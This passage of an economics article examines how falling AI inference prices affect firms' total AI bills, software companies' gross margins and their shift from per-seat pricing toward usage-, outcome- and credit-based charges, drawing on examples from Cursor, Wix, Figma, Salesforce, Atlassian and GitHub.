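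A reader named Mira made a similar point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Mira expected the cost of completed work, including retries, checking software and human approval, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year. Mira gave no data, but the arithmetic supports this guess wherever people do the checking.

Zhu tried to measure the trend by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used to complete a fixed set of tests, then adjusting for capability as before. Three versions of the series gave rises of 0.31 and 0.79 log points per year and a fall of 0.48, and every interval included zero. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the first version of the paper because the data did not establish it.

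Zhu points out that these results cannot test Epoch AI's figure, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, the set of models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach some score. Artificial Analysis also counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in earlier months. The cost of completed tasks may have fallen fast, but public data can't yet show whether it did. Zhu thinks finding out would require monthly token counts.

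### How a bill rises while prices fall

A firm's AI bill is the product of four numbers:

bill = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A price list shows only the price per token. If that price falls 13-fold but the firm redesigns its product so that each task takes 30 times as many tokens, the bill more than doubles, even with no new customers and no extra failures.

One cause of rising token use is hidden reasoning, and models differ greatly in how much of it they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks, so it must have used roughly seven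 times as many tokens. A firm that switches to a model with a lower list price could therefore increase its bill.

Agents, which work through a job by opening files, running programs and reading the results, use far more tokens still. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. On average, a job took more than 1,000 times as many tokens as either a chat about a coding problem or a coding question answered in one step.

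Most of these are input tokens, because the agent sends the whole history of the job back to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history and the job takes 40 steps. By the end, the history holds 200,000 tokens, but the agent has sent 4.1 million in total. Discounts for cached text make this repetition cheaper, but Bai and colleagues found that input still made up most of the cost.

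Spending more did not reliably produce better work. When the same model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the token counts differed 30-fold. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest attempt and the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

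Buyers who pay by the token also pay for failed attempts to repair a program. All eight models failed on the same 100 of the 500 tasks, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 tasks that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop.

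These costs are hard to budget for. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting a task, the predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were consistently too low. Human estimates of difficulty did not help much either. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens, since the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 shows that less waste is possible. But these agents still work by rereading a growing history, which becomes more expensive as jobs get longer.

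The research firm Gartner (2026) gives a much lower multiple for agents, 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. Gartner does not explain in its press release how it reached this range. The range is for AI tasks in general, whereas Bai and colleagues compared a complete software repair with a conversation, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

Gartner also forecasts that by 2030 AI providers will pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a model with a trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). A tenfold fall over five years is only about 37% a year. Gartner holds the size of the model fixed, so its forecast, unlike Epoch AI's measure, leaves out the gains from distilling large models into small ones.

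Gartner nevertheless expects total spending on inference to rise, because providers will keep part of the saving and customers will use more tokens. This is plausible on Gartner's own numbers. Even if providers passed on a tenfold fall in their costs in full, a task moved from a chatbot to an agent would cost between half and three times as much as before. But this is only a forecast, and Gartner sells advice on the subject.

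Buyers also spend their savings on better models. Zhang and colleagues found that a token of constant quality cost 71% less after a year, but the average price OpenRouter customers paid per token fell by only 17%. If customers had kept buying the same quality, a $100 bill for a fixed number of tokens would have fallen to $29. Instead it fell to $83, and roughly speaking, the $54 difference paid for models that were more capable, faster or able to read longer texts. Customers chose these upgrades, since they can change models by editing one line of code.

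OpenRouter's customers also bought many more tokens. Weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. Some of that growth came from new customers, so it does not show how any one firm's bill changed. Total spending on the marketplace clearly rose very fast while the price of a given quality fell. CatalystNeuro expects the same pattern for AI in general.

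If a firm's AI bill grows because it has more customers or its product does more valuable work, that may be good news. The rising bill doesn't contradict the premise, which is about the cost of a given piece of work. Epoch AI argued in its February article that although a buyer pays for inference again with every use, the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly that the burden may not last. This holds for a firm whose product stays the same, but is less comforting for one that must offer the newest capability every year to keep its customers.

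### Which firms receive the 47%

The firms that come closest to saving 47% per quarter buy AI under conditions similar to those Epoch AI measured. They sell a well-defined task at a fixed standard, check the results automatically and switch models soon after a cheaper one appears. A firm that labels product photographs or sorts support requests by topic might fit, provided that models have only recently become good enough for its task. If models could already do the task two years ago, a saving of 32% per quarter is a better guess.

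A firm that is slow to switch to cheaper models can miss much of the saving. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a month on AI and costs fall by 47% at the end of each quarter. If it moves to the cheapest adequate model every quarter, it spends about $59,000 over the year. If it waits until the end of the year, it spends $120,000, or about $61,000 more, and only then gets the whole 13-fold reduction. But switching every quarter means testing a new model four times a year, and for a small firm the engineers' time could cost more than the difference.

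Some firms cannot switch models quickly. A company that sells software to hospitals or banks may need its customers' approval for each change. While it waits, its costs follow the list price of its current model. Matched-model indexes suggest that list prices fall by about 7% to 14% per year, or not at all for the most popular models. Other firms can switch freely but employ people to check the output. Their AI costs may fall as fast as Epoch AI's measure, but the smaller inference's share of the total cost, the less the cost of the finished work will fall.

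A firm that sells a coding agent probably benefits least from falling prices. Its customers expect the best model available and give the agent longer jobs each year, so its cost per job may rise even as every capability gets cheaper. It can recover part of the saving by sending routine steps to small models and keeping the expensive model for hard ones, as Gartner recommends. If routine steps account for 80% of its AI bill and their cost falls 13-fold in a year, while the cost of the hard steps stays the same, the bill shrinks to 26% of its original size. The hard steps then make up about three-quarters of it.

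## What falling AI costs do to software margins

Cheaper inference can raise a software firm's profits only if the firm spends a meaningful share of its revenue on inference, which is the argument's third premise. Most established software companies still seem to spend little on it. But some AI-first products, in which the model does most of what the customer pays for, have cost more to run than they earned.

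### The arithmetic of a gross margin

For a product with a fixed price, the effect of inference on gross margin follows from one formula:

gross margin = (price − other direct costs − inference cost per unit × units used) ÷ price

A unit can be a request, a document or any other measure of use. Other direct costs include hosting and customer support.

Suppose a product sells for $100 a month, with $40 of inference and $15 of other direct costs per customer. Its gross margin is 45%. If inference gets 47% cheaper each quarter while performance and use stay the same, the inference bill falls to $21.20 after one quarter and the margin rises to about 64%. After four quarters, the bill is $3.16 and the margin is about 82%. The margin rises by about 19 percentage points in the first quarter and by fewer than three in the fourth. It can't exceed 85% because the $15 of other costs remains.

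Heavier use can cancel the whole gain. If each customer's use grows about 1.9-fold per quarter (1 ÷ 0.53), the firm's inference cost per customer stays the same, and its margin stays at 45%. At that rate, each customer's use grows about 13-fold in a year. That sounds extreme for a person typing questions, but not for a product that moves from answering questions to running agents.

The margin also does not improve if the firm has to offer the newest model to keep its customers, because the 47% fall applies only to a fixed level of performance. If each new model costs as much per unit at launch as the last one did, inference stays at $40. If the best model gets more expensive to run, as it did in the MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues, the product can quickly become unprofitable.

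| What happens over the year | Inference per customer at the end | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference falls 47% per quarter, with no other change | $3.16 | 82% |
| Inference falls 32% per quarter, the rate for abilities models reached two years ago | $8.55 | 76% |
| Inference falls 47% per quarter and use grows 1.9-fold per quarter | About $40 | About 45% |
| The firm always uses the newest model, at an unchanged cost per unit | $40 | 45% |
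| The newest model does a quarter of the work by cost, and the rest gets 47% cheaper per quarter | $12.37 | 73% |
| The firm always uses the newest model, and its cost per unit triples | $120 | −35% |

A few heavy users can also account for most of the average cost. The $40 average could come from 90% of customers using $11 of inference each and 10% using $300. The firm would then earn a 74% margin on the light users and lose $215 a month on each heavy user. Cursor, an AI coding assistant, has had a similar problem. According to Newcomer, its largest losses came from individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily, while its business plans, which charge partly by use, had much better margins. In the example, two quarters of price falls would bring the firm to about break-even on the heavy users, provided they didn't respond by using more.

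### Free users and reported margins

Published margins are hard to compare because companies differ in how they account for the cost of serving free users. The Information reported that some startups count part of their inference costs as a marketing expense instead of a cost of delivering the product. This raises their gross margins, which investors watch closely, without changing their total losses.

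The way a firm accounts for free users can greatly change its gross margin. Suppose the $100 product has nine free users for every paying customer, and each free user costs $2 a month in inference. The firm then spends $18 a month on free users per paying customer. Its gross margin is 27% if it counts that money as a direct cost, but 45% if it counts it as marketing.

Many companies also report a "non-GAAP" gross margin, which departs from standard US accounting rules by leaving out costs such as employees' share awards. It tends to be a little higher.

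### Established software companies

AI has hardly affected the margin of the typical software company. The benchmarking firm Benchmarkit found that the median gross margin in software was still above 80% in 2026 and had been stable for four years, according to CloudZero (2026). CloudZero sells tools for tracking AI and cloud spending, so it has a commercial reason to stress that AI hurts margins. It also reports that in February 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, to quantify its higher AI spending where possible. Doximity replied that the amount was not material for the nine months to December 2025.

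Heavy use of AI features does not always noticeably lower a company's margin. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, had 5 million monthly users of its AI assistant, Rovo, and use of its AI credits was growing by more than 20% a month. Its adjusted gross margin was still about 89% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the finance blog The SaaS CFO (2026). The blog attributes this to how Atlassian organizes its customers' data, which lets the model find relevant information with less text. In the company's own tests, this reduced tokens per query by 48%. Since all of Atlassian's direct costs come to about 11% of revenue, free inference could add at most about 11 points to its margin.

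AI costs have reduced margins more at the design-software company Figma. Its gross margin fell from roughly 92% earlier in 2025 to 86% in the fourth quarter, a drop that Fortune (2026) linked to the cost of running AI inference at scale. Figma (2026) reported that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 grew 48% from a year earlier, while its gross profit grew 40%. Because gross profit grew more slowly than revenue, the margin fell; these growth rates would lower a 90% margin to about 85%.

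Figma's shares nevertheless fell about 16% after those results, and The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* attributed the drop to the company's AI spending. A margin of 85% is still higher than in most industries, but investors had valued Figma as a business whose costs barely rise with use, and the results gave them reason to doubt that.

Canva, another design company, let AI costs slow its growth. In August 2026 it cut its revenue growth forecast for the year from 30% to 20%, because its new AI features cost more to run than expected and it had delayed their wider release. Chief executive Melanie Perkins wrote to shareholders that Canva had been "relying too heavily on frontier models." She said in *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the company had reduced its cost per AI task by nearly 90% since April.

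At Epoch AI's average rate, costs would have fallen by about 57% over those four months. Canva beat that rate by changing how it used AI. According to The SaaS CFO, it moved free users to its own cheaper models and kept the expensive ones for paying customers. Canva had been paying for more capability than many tasks needed, so it could get several quarters' worth of savings at once. A firm can make that change only once, and its costs will probably fall more slowly afterwards.

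Perkins also said that people using the new version of Canva AI made three times as many designs as people using the old one. The effect on the AI bill per user is still unclear. The two figures can't be multiplied, because the 90% fall compares August with the April launch, while the threefold increase compares the new version with the old.

### AI-first products

AI-first products have much lower margins and depend far more on the cost of inference. The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending January 2026, so it spent $1.23 delivering its product for each dollar of revenue. The true cost was probably higher, because The Information cited Cursor as a startup that books some of its inference as marketing.

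Cursor's margin had turned slightly positive by April, according to the market-research firm Sacra, which credited Cursor's own model, Composer, and a shift of more requests to cheaper models. The mix of customers probably helped too, since large companies now bring in about 60% of Cursor's revenue and Newcomer had found business plans much more profitable than individual ones. With several changes happening at once, the improvement doesn't show how much Cursor gained from falling AI prices.

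Its rival Windsurf had "very negative" margins in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *High costs and thin margins threatening AI coding startups*. The article gives no number and cites only one anonymous person close to the company, which is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the arithmetic above: customers expect a coding assistant to offer the latest models, which are also the most expensive.

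The most detailed public example is Base44, an app builder owned by the website company Wix. A customer describes an app in ordinary language, and Base44 writes the code. In its second-quarter results, Wix (2026) said that Base44 had begun the year with an adjusted gross margin near zero and would reach about 60% in the second half. The main reason was Base 1, a model Wix trained itself and introduced in June.

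The 60% was a forecast, although Wix's finance chief, Lior Shemesh, said on the earnings call that Base44 had already reached that range (StatementDog, *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The forecast probably leaves out free users, because Shemesh discussed their inference as part of sales and marketing expenses. He said that free users' inference was still rising. Two analysts asked what share of Base44's requests ran on Base 1, but the executives gave no figure.

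Wix's accounts show that AI can lower a whole company's margin. Its total adjusted gross margin was 67% in the second quarter, three points lower than a year earlier, while the margin of its core website business was stable. *Wix ups full-year targets as Base44 demand accelerates and Q3 grows* (2025) had already reported that Wix expected a gross margin of 68% to 69% for 2025 because of AI costs at Base44.

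Wix forecast that Base44's improving margin would add only about two points to the company's total margin between the first and second halves of 2026. Base44 brings in roughly a tenth of Wix's revenue, so a rise in its margin from zero to 60% should add about six points. Some of the improvement may have come before July, or other costs may have offset it.

Investor surveys cover more companies in less detail. ICONIQ, an investment firm that backs software companies, found that AI products had an average gross margin of 45% in 2025. The companies expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027, according to CloudZero. The eight-point gain expected in 2026 is far smaller than the 37 points in the example with constant use and performance. Either inference makes up a small part of these companies' direct costs, or the companies expect upgrades, heavier use and lower prices to absorb most of the saving.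 Bessemer, a venture capital firm, reported gross margins of about 25% for the fastest-growing AI startups, with many below zero.

| Company or group | Gross margin | Period | Who reported it | Inference for free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | About 89%, adjusted | January to March 2026 | The company, via The SaaS CFO | Not stated |
| Figma | 86% | October to December 2025 | Fortune | Not stated |
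| Median software company | Above 80% | 2026 report | Benchmarkit, via CloudZero | Not stated |
| Wix, whole company | 67%, adjusted | April to June 2026 | The company, via StatementDog | Base44's appears under marketing |
| Base44 | Near zero, adjusted | Start of 2026 | Wix | Probably left out |
| Base44 | About 60%, adjusted (forecast) | July to December 2026 | Wix | Probably left out |
| Cursor | −23% | November 2025 to January 2026 | The Information | Probably left out in part |
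| AI products, average | 45% | 2025 | ICONIQ investor survey, via CloudZero | Not stated |
| AI products, average | 53% (projection) | 2026 | ICONIQ investor survey, via CloudZero | Not stated |

The premise therefore holds for AI-first products but not yet for the typical software company. A survey by the investment bank KeyBanc similarly found that AI-first companies grew faster in 2025 than companies that had added AI to existing products, but had lower margins (EconoTimes, *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins*, 2026).

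### Which firms gain most

A firm's gain from cheaper inference depends mainly on how much of its product is model output and whose model it runs.

Firms that add AI as a small feature, as Atlassian does, spend little on it, so falling AI costs can't raise their margins much. If AI caused the whole six-point drop in Figma's margin, a 13-fold fall in inference costs would restore about five and a half points. The main benefit for these firms is that they can add more AI without hurting an already high margin.

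In theory, firms that mainly resell model output have the most to gain from falling costs. A firm like the one in the $100 example could go from a mediocre business to one as profitable as conventional software, but only if its customers are content with today's performance. A service that transcribes dentists' notes might have such customers, because a better model adds little once the notes are accurate. A coding assistant usually doesn't, because programmers can tell when a rival's model fixes bugs that theirs can't.

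Firms that run their own or open-weight models can lower their costs without waiting for an AI developer to cut its prices. They can also train a small model for a single job. Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, said that Base 1 did better than the leading developers' models on Base44's work, though not in general, and cost far less. Firms can build on an existing model, as Cursor did with an open-weight one from China, Asia Times reported.

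However, gross margin overstates how much these firms save. CloudZero recommends counting the cost of training models for future features as research spending, which gross margin excludes. A firm that does this can report a much higher gross margin while spending much of the saving on training.

Falling prices can also make an in-house model a bad investment. A firm that pays an AI developer $400,000 a month might spend $2 million to train its own model, which would do the same work for $100,000 a month. At current prices the project would pay for itself in about seven months. But if equally good outside models get 47% cheaper each quarter, the firm's bill would fall anyway, to $212,000 a month in the second quarter, $112,000 in the third and $60,000 in the fourth. The in-house model would save about $1.3 million before outside models became cheaper to use, so it would never earn back the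 cost of training it.

The firm could reduce its own running costs over time, but this would probably take more engineering or another round of training. The firm's size matters more, because with ten times the traffic, the model would save $3 million a month at first and pay for itself within weeks. This helps explain why Cursor and Wix train their own models, and why a small firm is usually better off switching between other companies' models as they get cheaper.

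### Why the gain often doesn't last

Even a firm that captures the full saving may not keep it as profit, partly because its product tends to do more work for each customer. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that the inference cost of each workflow run by an AI agent would rise more than fivefold through 2028, despite falling model prices. In the $100 example, a fivefold rise would bring inference to $200 per customer. But Gartner assumes that workflows will become more complex, and customers may be willing to pay more for those.

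A firm can also choose to spend the saving on growth. Wix planned to spend all of its gross margin improvement in the second half of 2026 on sales and marketing, mostly to win customers for Base44. Its sales and marketing expenses had already reached $173 million in the second quarter, up 67% from a year earlier, according to CTech (2026).

In November Wix lowered its forecast for 2026 free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, from the high teens to about 16% of revenue. EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026) reported that the main reason was marketing and sales spending for Base44. Wix may earn the money back if the new customers stay. But Base44's first annual subscribers were only just coming up for renewal in August, so Wix could not yet say how many would renew.

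Competition can also keep falling AI costs from raising margins for long, since a firm's rivals can usually buy the same cheaper models. A firm that switches first can earn a higher margin for a few months. Once its rivals catch up, any firm can use the saving to cut prices or offer more for the same money, and the others may have to follow.

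## How software firms change what they charge for

When AI gets cheaper for a software firm, its customers gain only if the firm lowers its prices or gives them more for the same money. The argument's fourth premise is that competition determines how much of the saving customers get. The most visible change so far is in what firms charge for. Since 2025, several large firms have added charges for AI work on top of their per-seat prices, and some have begun to charge for results.

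### How much of a saving reaches customers

Economists measure pass-through like this:

pass-through = fall in price ÷ fall in cost per customer

In the $100 example, the cost of inference falls from $40 to $3.16 per customer in a year. If the firm passes the full saving on to customers, the price drops to about $63 and gross profit stays at $45 per customer. If it keeps the saving, the price stays at $100 and gross profit rises to about $82. Gross margin rises even when the firm passes on the full saving, from 45% to 71%, because the same $45 is a larger share of a lower price, so a rising margin isn't proof that a firm kept the saving.

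Strong competition pushes pass-through toward 100% when all rivals can buy the same cheaper model. A saving that rivals can't copy doesn't create the same pressure. When Wix trained its own model for Base44, its competitors' costs didn't change, so nothing forced Wix to cut its price.

A firm with no close rivals usually passes on part of a saving too, because a lower price brings in more customers. In the simplest textbook case, the number of customers is a − p, where p is the price and a is the price at which nobody buys. If each customer costs c to serve, the firm's profit is (p − c) × (a − p), which is highest when:

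p = (a + c) ÷ 2

The price then falls by half of any fall in cost. The $100 product would end the year at about $82, with a gross profit of about $63 per customer. If demand responds to price differently, the share of the cost savings passed on to customers can be higher or lower.

Switching costs let a firm keep more of the saving from cheaper AI. Suppose a rival charges $63 a month, but moving to it would cost a customer $240 in retraining and lost work. Spread over a year, that is $20 a month, so the current supplier can charge up to about $83 before the customer has a reason to leave. A long contract delays price cuts however strong the competition is. A customer who signed for three years at $100 a month gets no price cut until renewal, but may then get most of the saving at once.

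Going by published prices per user, software firms have so far passed on little of the fall in AI costs. Salesforce (2025), the largest seller of software for managing customer relationships, raised the price of its Enterprise and Unlimited editions on 1 August 2025. The rise was about 6%, according to IT Brew (2025), and came with new AI features in every paid plan of Slack, its messaging program. Because customers also got more features, the rise doesn't show what Salesforce would have charged without them.

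Firms can also pass on savings without changing the list price. In 2025 Atlassian doubled the AI credits included in its subscriptions. This halved the price per credit for customers who use all their credits, but didn't help those who were already leaving some unused.

Software firms are also discounting their AI products. In September 2026, The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and the personnel-software company Workday were offering new discounts to clients and consulting partners tired of pricing changes. Customers had become choosier about which tools they bought. The competition comes partly from AI developers. AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor accounted for 8% of spending in data from the purchasing-software firm Zip, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI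 and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*.

Competition appears to be starting to push sellers to pass lower AI costs on to customers through discounts. This is hard to measure because discounts are private and easier to withdraw than a price cut is to reverse. Cheaper inference makes the discounts affordable, though The Information attributed them to competition for customers.

### Seats, usage, outcomes and mixtures

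How a software firm charges determines who pays for heavy AI use and how the bill changes when an AI agent replaces a person. In a hypothetical example, a retailer has 50 support staff, who each handle 400 customer requests a month. Its software vendor then adds an AI agent that attempts 10,000 of the 20,000 monthly requests and resolves 6,400 of those, or 64%, the rate that Salesforce (2026) reported for its own help agent. People handle the other 13,600, so the retailer now needs only 34 staff. Inference costs the vendor 10 cents per attempt, or $1,000 a month.

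| Pricing | Terms | Monthly bill before the agent | Monthly bill with the agent | Left for the vendor after inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | $100 per person | $5,000 | $3,400 | $2,400 |
| Usage | 25 cents per request, whoever handles it | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Outcome | 75 cents per request the AI resolves | – | $4,800 | $3,800 |
| Mixed | $100 per person, plus 25 cents per AI attempt beyond 4,000 | $5,000 | $4,900 | $3,900 |

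With seat pricing, the vendor bears the whole risk of heavy use. It also loses revenue when its product works well. If one agent does the work of 16 users, the vendor loses 16 paid seats and has to pay for the agent's inference. Microsoft executive Rajesh Jha has suggested selling seats for AI agents, The Information reported. But a customer that replaces 16 users with one agent will probably want to pay for only one seat.

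Usage pricing moves some of the risk to the customer, and how much depends on the unit the vendor charges for. The retailer's bill doubles if twice as many requests arrive, but it stays at $5,000 if conversations become twice as long, and the vendor pays for the extra tokens. Charging by the token moves that risk to the customer too. Under usage pricing, the vendor loses no revenue when an agent replaces a person, because the work still passes through its software.

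Under outcome pricing, the vendor bears the cost of failed attempts. If the AI resolved only 4,000 requests, the customer's bill would drop to $3,000, but the vendor would still owe $1,000 for inference. This gives the vendor a reason to buy a better model. A model that cost 15 cents per attempt instead of 10 would add $500 to the vendor's costs, but if it raised the success rate to 74%, revenue would rise by $750. Adobe said in April 2026 that it would start charging for AI agents only when they work, according to The Information.

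Outcome-based pricing requires the software firm and the buyer to agree on what counts as success, which is difficult. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, points out that a closed service request doesn't always mean the customer got a satisfactory answer. Charging for extra sales is harder still, because somebody has to estimate how many sales the buyer would have made without the AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing*, adds that a successful agent can cost the buyer more than ordinary software.

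Mixed pricing splits the risk between the vendor and the customer. The vendor covers normal use out of the seat fee, and the customer pays for anything beyond an allowance. If an agent replaces people, the vendor loses seats but gains metered work, so in the example its revenue falls by only $100.

None of the four contracts automatically passes cheaper inference on to the retailer. If inference gets 13 times cheaper, the vendor's monthly bill drops from $1,000 to $77, and under every contract in the table the vendor keeps the $923 difference unless the retailer negotiates a new price. A contract would pass on the savings automatically if its charges followed the vendor's own costs, such as a charge per token at the AI developer's rates.

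### What four companies changed

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, uses a meter of that kind. On 27 April 2026, it announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would move to usage-based billing on 1 June (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). GitHub kept its monthly prices, which range from $10 for an individual to $39 for each user in a large company (GitHub, 2026). Each plan now includes credits worth its monthly price, and Copilot deducts credits based on the tokens used and the model's listed API rate. Simple code completion doesn't use credits. Customers who run out can buy more credits, but they can no longer keep working for free on a cheaper model.

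At Anthropic's list prices, a $10 allowance would cover about 89 requests on Claude Fable 5.2, or about 714 on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, assuming requests like those in the $30-a-seat example. Developers now keep the saving if they switch when a cheaper model becomes good enough. If they always want the newest model, they pay for it themselves, whereas GitHub used to absorb much of the cost.

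Atlassian announced on 1 September 2026 that it would meter more kinds of usage, with billing for most of them to begin on 3 December. Customers still pay for seats, but Atlassian also counts credits for its AI assistant Rovo, steps in automated workflows, and support requests that an AI agent resolves without a person. According to Atlassian's *UBP FAQs*, each customer's organization shares one monthly allowance for each kind of usage, and unused capacity expires. Usage beyond the allowance is on by default for most customers, but administrators can cap it or turn it off.

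TechRepublic's *Atlassian Will Meter Rovo and Automation Dec. 3* lists the charges for use beyond a customer's allowance as 1 cent per Rovo credit and 50 cents per 1,000 automation steps. Beyond the allowance, running a four-step workflow 10,000 times in a month would cost $20. Atlassian expects most customers to stay within their allowances, but those on Enterprise plans lose the unlimited automation they had before.

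The work-management company monday.com requires customers who joined its main platform on or after 6 May 2026 and received its new offer to buy credits as well as seats. The minimum is 1,000 credits a month on the Basic plan, 2,000 on Standard or 3,000 on Pro, according to its help page *The pricing model for monday AI portfolio*. The AI note-taker uses 120 credits per hour of meeting, so the Basic minimum covers a little over eight hours. An agent uses roughly 150 to 250 credits on a single complex task, so the same minimum might cover only four to six such tasks.

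Salesforce prices Agentforce, its AI agents, in several different units. These are the main prices from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, with the voice rate from its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026).

| What the customer pays for | Price |
|---|---|
| A standard action, such as looking up an order | 10 cents (20 credits) |
| A voice action | 15 cents (30 credits) |
| A conversation | $2 |
| A request resolved by the Help Agent | $2 |
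| A user license with metered use | $5 per month, plus credits |
| An add-on with unmetered use by employees | $125 or $150 per user per month |
| An Agentforce 1 edition | From $550 per user per month |

The unit a software firm charges for can matter more than a year of falling AI costs. In one of Salesforce's examples, a shopper asks where an order is, and the agent takes two actions to find out. The shop pays 20 cents if it is billed in credits for each action, or $2 if it is billed for the conversation. With 600 such questions a month, it would pay $120 or $1,200 for the same work.

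The list also keeps changing. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, which drew criticism, then added pricing by credits and later by resolutions, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for the company's users. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* described the company as favouring per-user pricing again near the end of its 2026 fiscal year. By August 2026 it was moving away from that model. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* used Salesforce as an example of how complicated it may be for software firms to replace subscriptions with charges for use and results. According to a summary in Le Fil IA's *Comment Salesforce revoit sa facturation de l'IA* (2026), Salesforce had begun to negotiate contracts based on the extra revenue or savings its AI produces. クラウド Watch's *Salesforce、エンタープライズ向けAI「Agentforce」の新エディションを発表*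 (2026) reported that the company announced new Core, Advanced and Max editions of Agentforce on 3 September.

Microsoft shows that seat pricing can survive these changes. In March 2026 it introduced another AI bundle priced by the seat, apparently betting that customers would accept ever-higher prices, The Information reported. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said business applications are moving to "seats plus consumption," and nearly 60% of Microsoft's customers for service software were buying usage-based credits, according to Nordqvist.

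### Credits in long contracts

When a vendor charges in credits, the price of a task is the price per credit times the number of credits the task uses. A contract that fixes both numbers also fixes the price of the task, so the vendor keeps any cost savings as profit.

Suppose a buyer signs a two-year contract for 100,000 actions a month at 10 cents each, or $120,000 a year. Inference costs the vendor 4 cents per action at first and gets 47% cheaper at the end of each quarter. Over the two years, the vendor spends about $25,400 on inference instead of the $96,000 it would have spent at the original cost. The buyer's bill doesn't change, so the vendor keeps the $70,600 difference.

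Salesforce's list price has followed the same pattern as the price in this example. Salesforce (2025) launched Flex Credits in May 2025 at $500 per 100,000, or 10 cents per action. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Put AI Agents on Usage Meters* (2026) reports the same price in October 2026. In those 17 months, a fixed level of AI performance would have become about 36 times cheaper at Epoch AI's average rate, and about nine times cheaper at the rate for abilities that models reached two years ago.

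Salesforce's gain is unclear, because it may have used the saving to run better models, and large customers may pay less than list price. But Salesforce never intended the price to follow its costs. It calls credits "value-based pricing" and compares them to paying $300 an hour for a lawyer and $30 an hour for a neighbor's teenager to mow the lawn.

A fixed price also protects the buyer. If each action needed twice as many tokens every quarter, the vendor's inference cost would rise slightly despite the falling price of AI, but the buyer would pay no more. This protection is weak when the vendor can change the number of credits per task. Atlassian (2026) reserves that right in contract terms that took effect on 1 October, and also charges for extra usage at its current rates unless the customer's order sets others. Credit usage may also change at monday.com, according to its help page. If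 a vendor raised an action from 20 credits to 30, the buyer would pay 50% more for the same work, even with no change in the price of a credit.

The simplest response for buyers is to sign for a shorter period or pay as they go, which Salesforce allows for Flex Credits. A buyer that needs a long contract can ask for a schedule of price cuts. In the two-year example, a 10% cut each quarter would save the buyer about $16,800 in the first year, roughly 70% of what the vendor gains from cheaper inference in that time. The contract should also fix the number of credits per task, since a lower price per credit is worth little if the vendor can raise that number. Nordqvist suggests finding out how the vendor treats retries, errors and unused credits.

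Customers can also supply the model themselves. On Salesforce's rate card, a prompt that runs on the customer's own model uses 2 credits, or 1 cent, compared with 16 credits for an advanced prompt on a model Salesforce provides. The customer then pays an AI developer separately for inference and keeps the saving when its price falls.

Flexible contracts help with a different problem, paying for unused seats. Salesforce customers with a Flex Agreement can convert user licenses into credits and back, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing*. Atlassian's *Introducing Flex* describes a single committed budget that a customer can spend on seats or usage. The retailer that went from 50 staff to 34 could use such a contract to avoid paying for 16 empty seats. But the customer still spends the money with the same vendor, and the price of a credit doesn't fall.

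### Why meters spread while costs fall

Firms began to meter AI just as it was getting much cheaper. This may seem odd, because phone companies moved toward unlimited calls as calls became cheap to carry. There are three plausible explanations, and the evidence for each comes from different companies.

Rising use best explains GitHub's change. GitHub says users could pay the same for a quick question as for a coding session lasting several hours, and that it had been absorbing much of the growing inference cost. Use is also growing fast at Salesforce, whose agents did 3.2 billion units of work for customers in the quarter it reported in August 2026, up 97% from the quarter before. If the cost of each unit fell by 47% over the same period, the total inference bill would still rise by about 4%. The pressure on a flat subscription would be smaller than this suggests, because part of the growth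 came from new customers, who bring new revenue.

The explanation works less well for Atlassian. Its gross margin is high despite heavy use of Rovo. One of its new meters also counts ordinary automation steps, which involve no AI model, so inference costs can't be the reason Atlassian charges for them. Steps that do use AI draw on Rovo credits instead.

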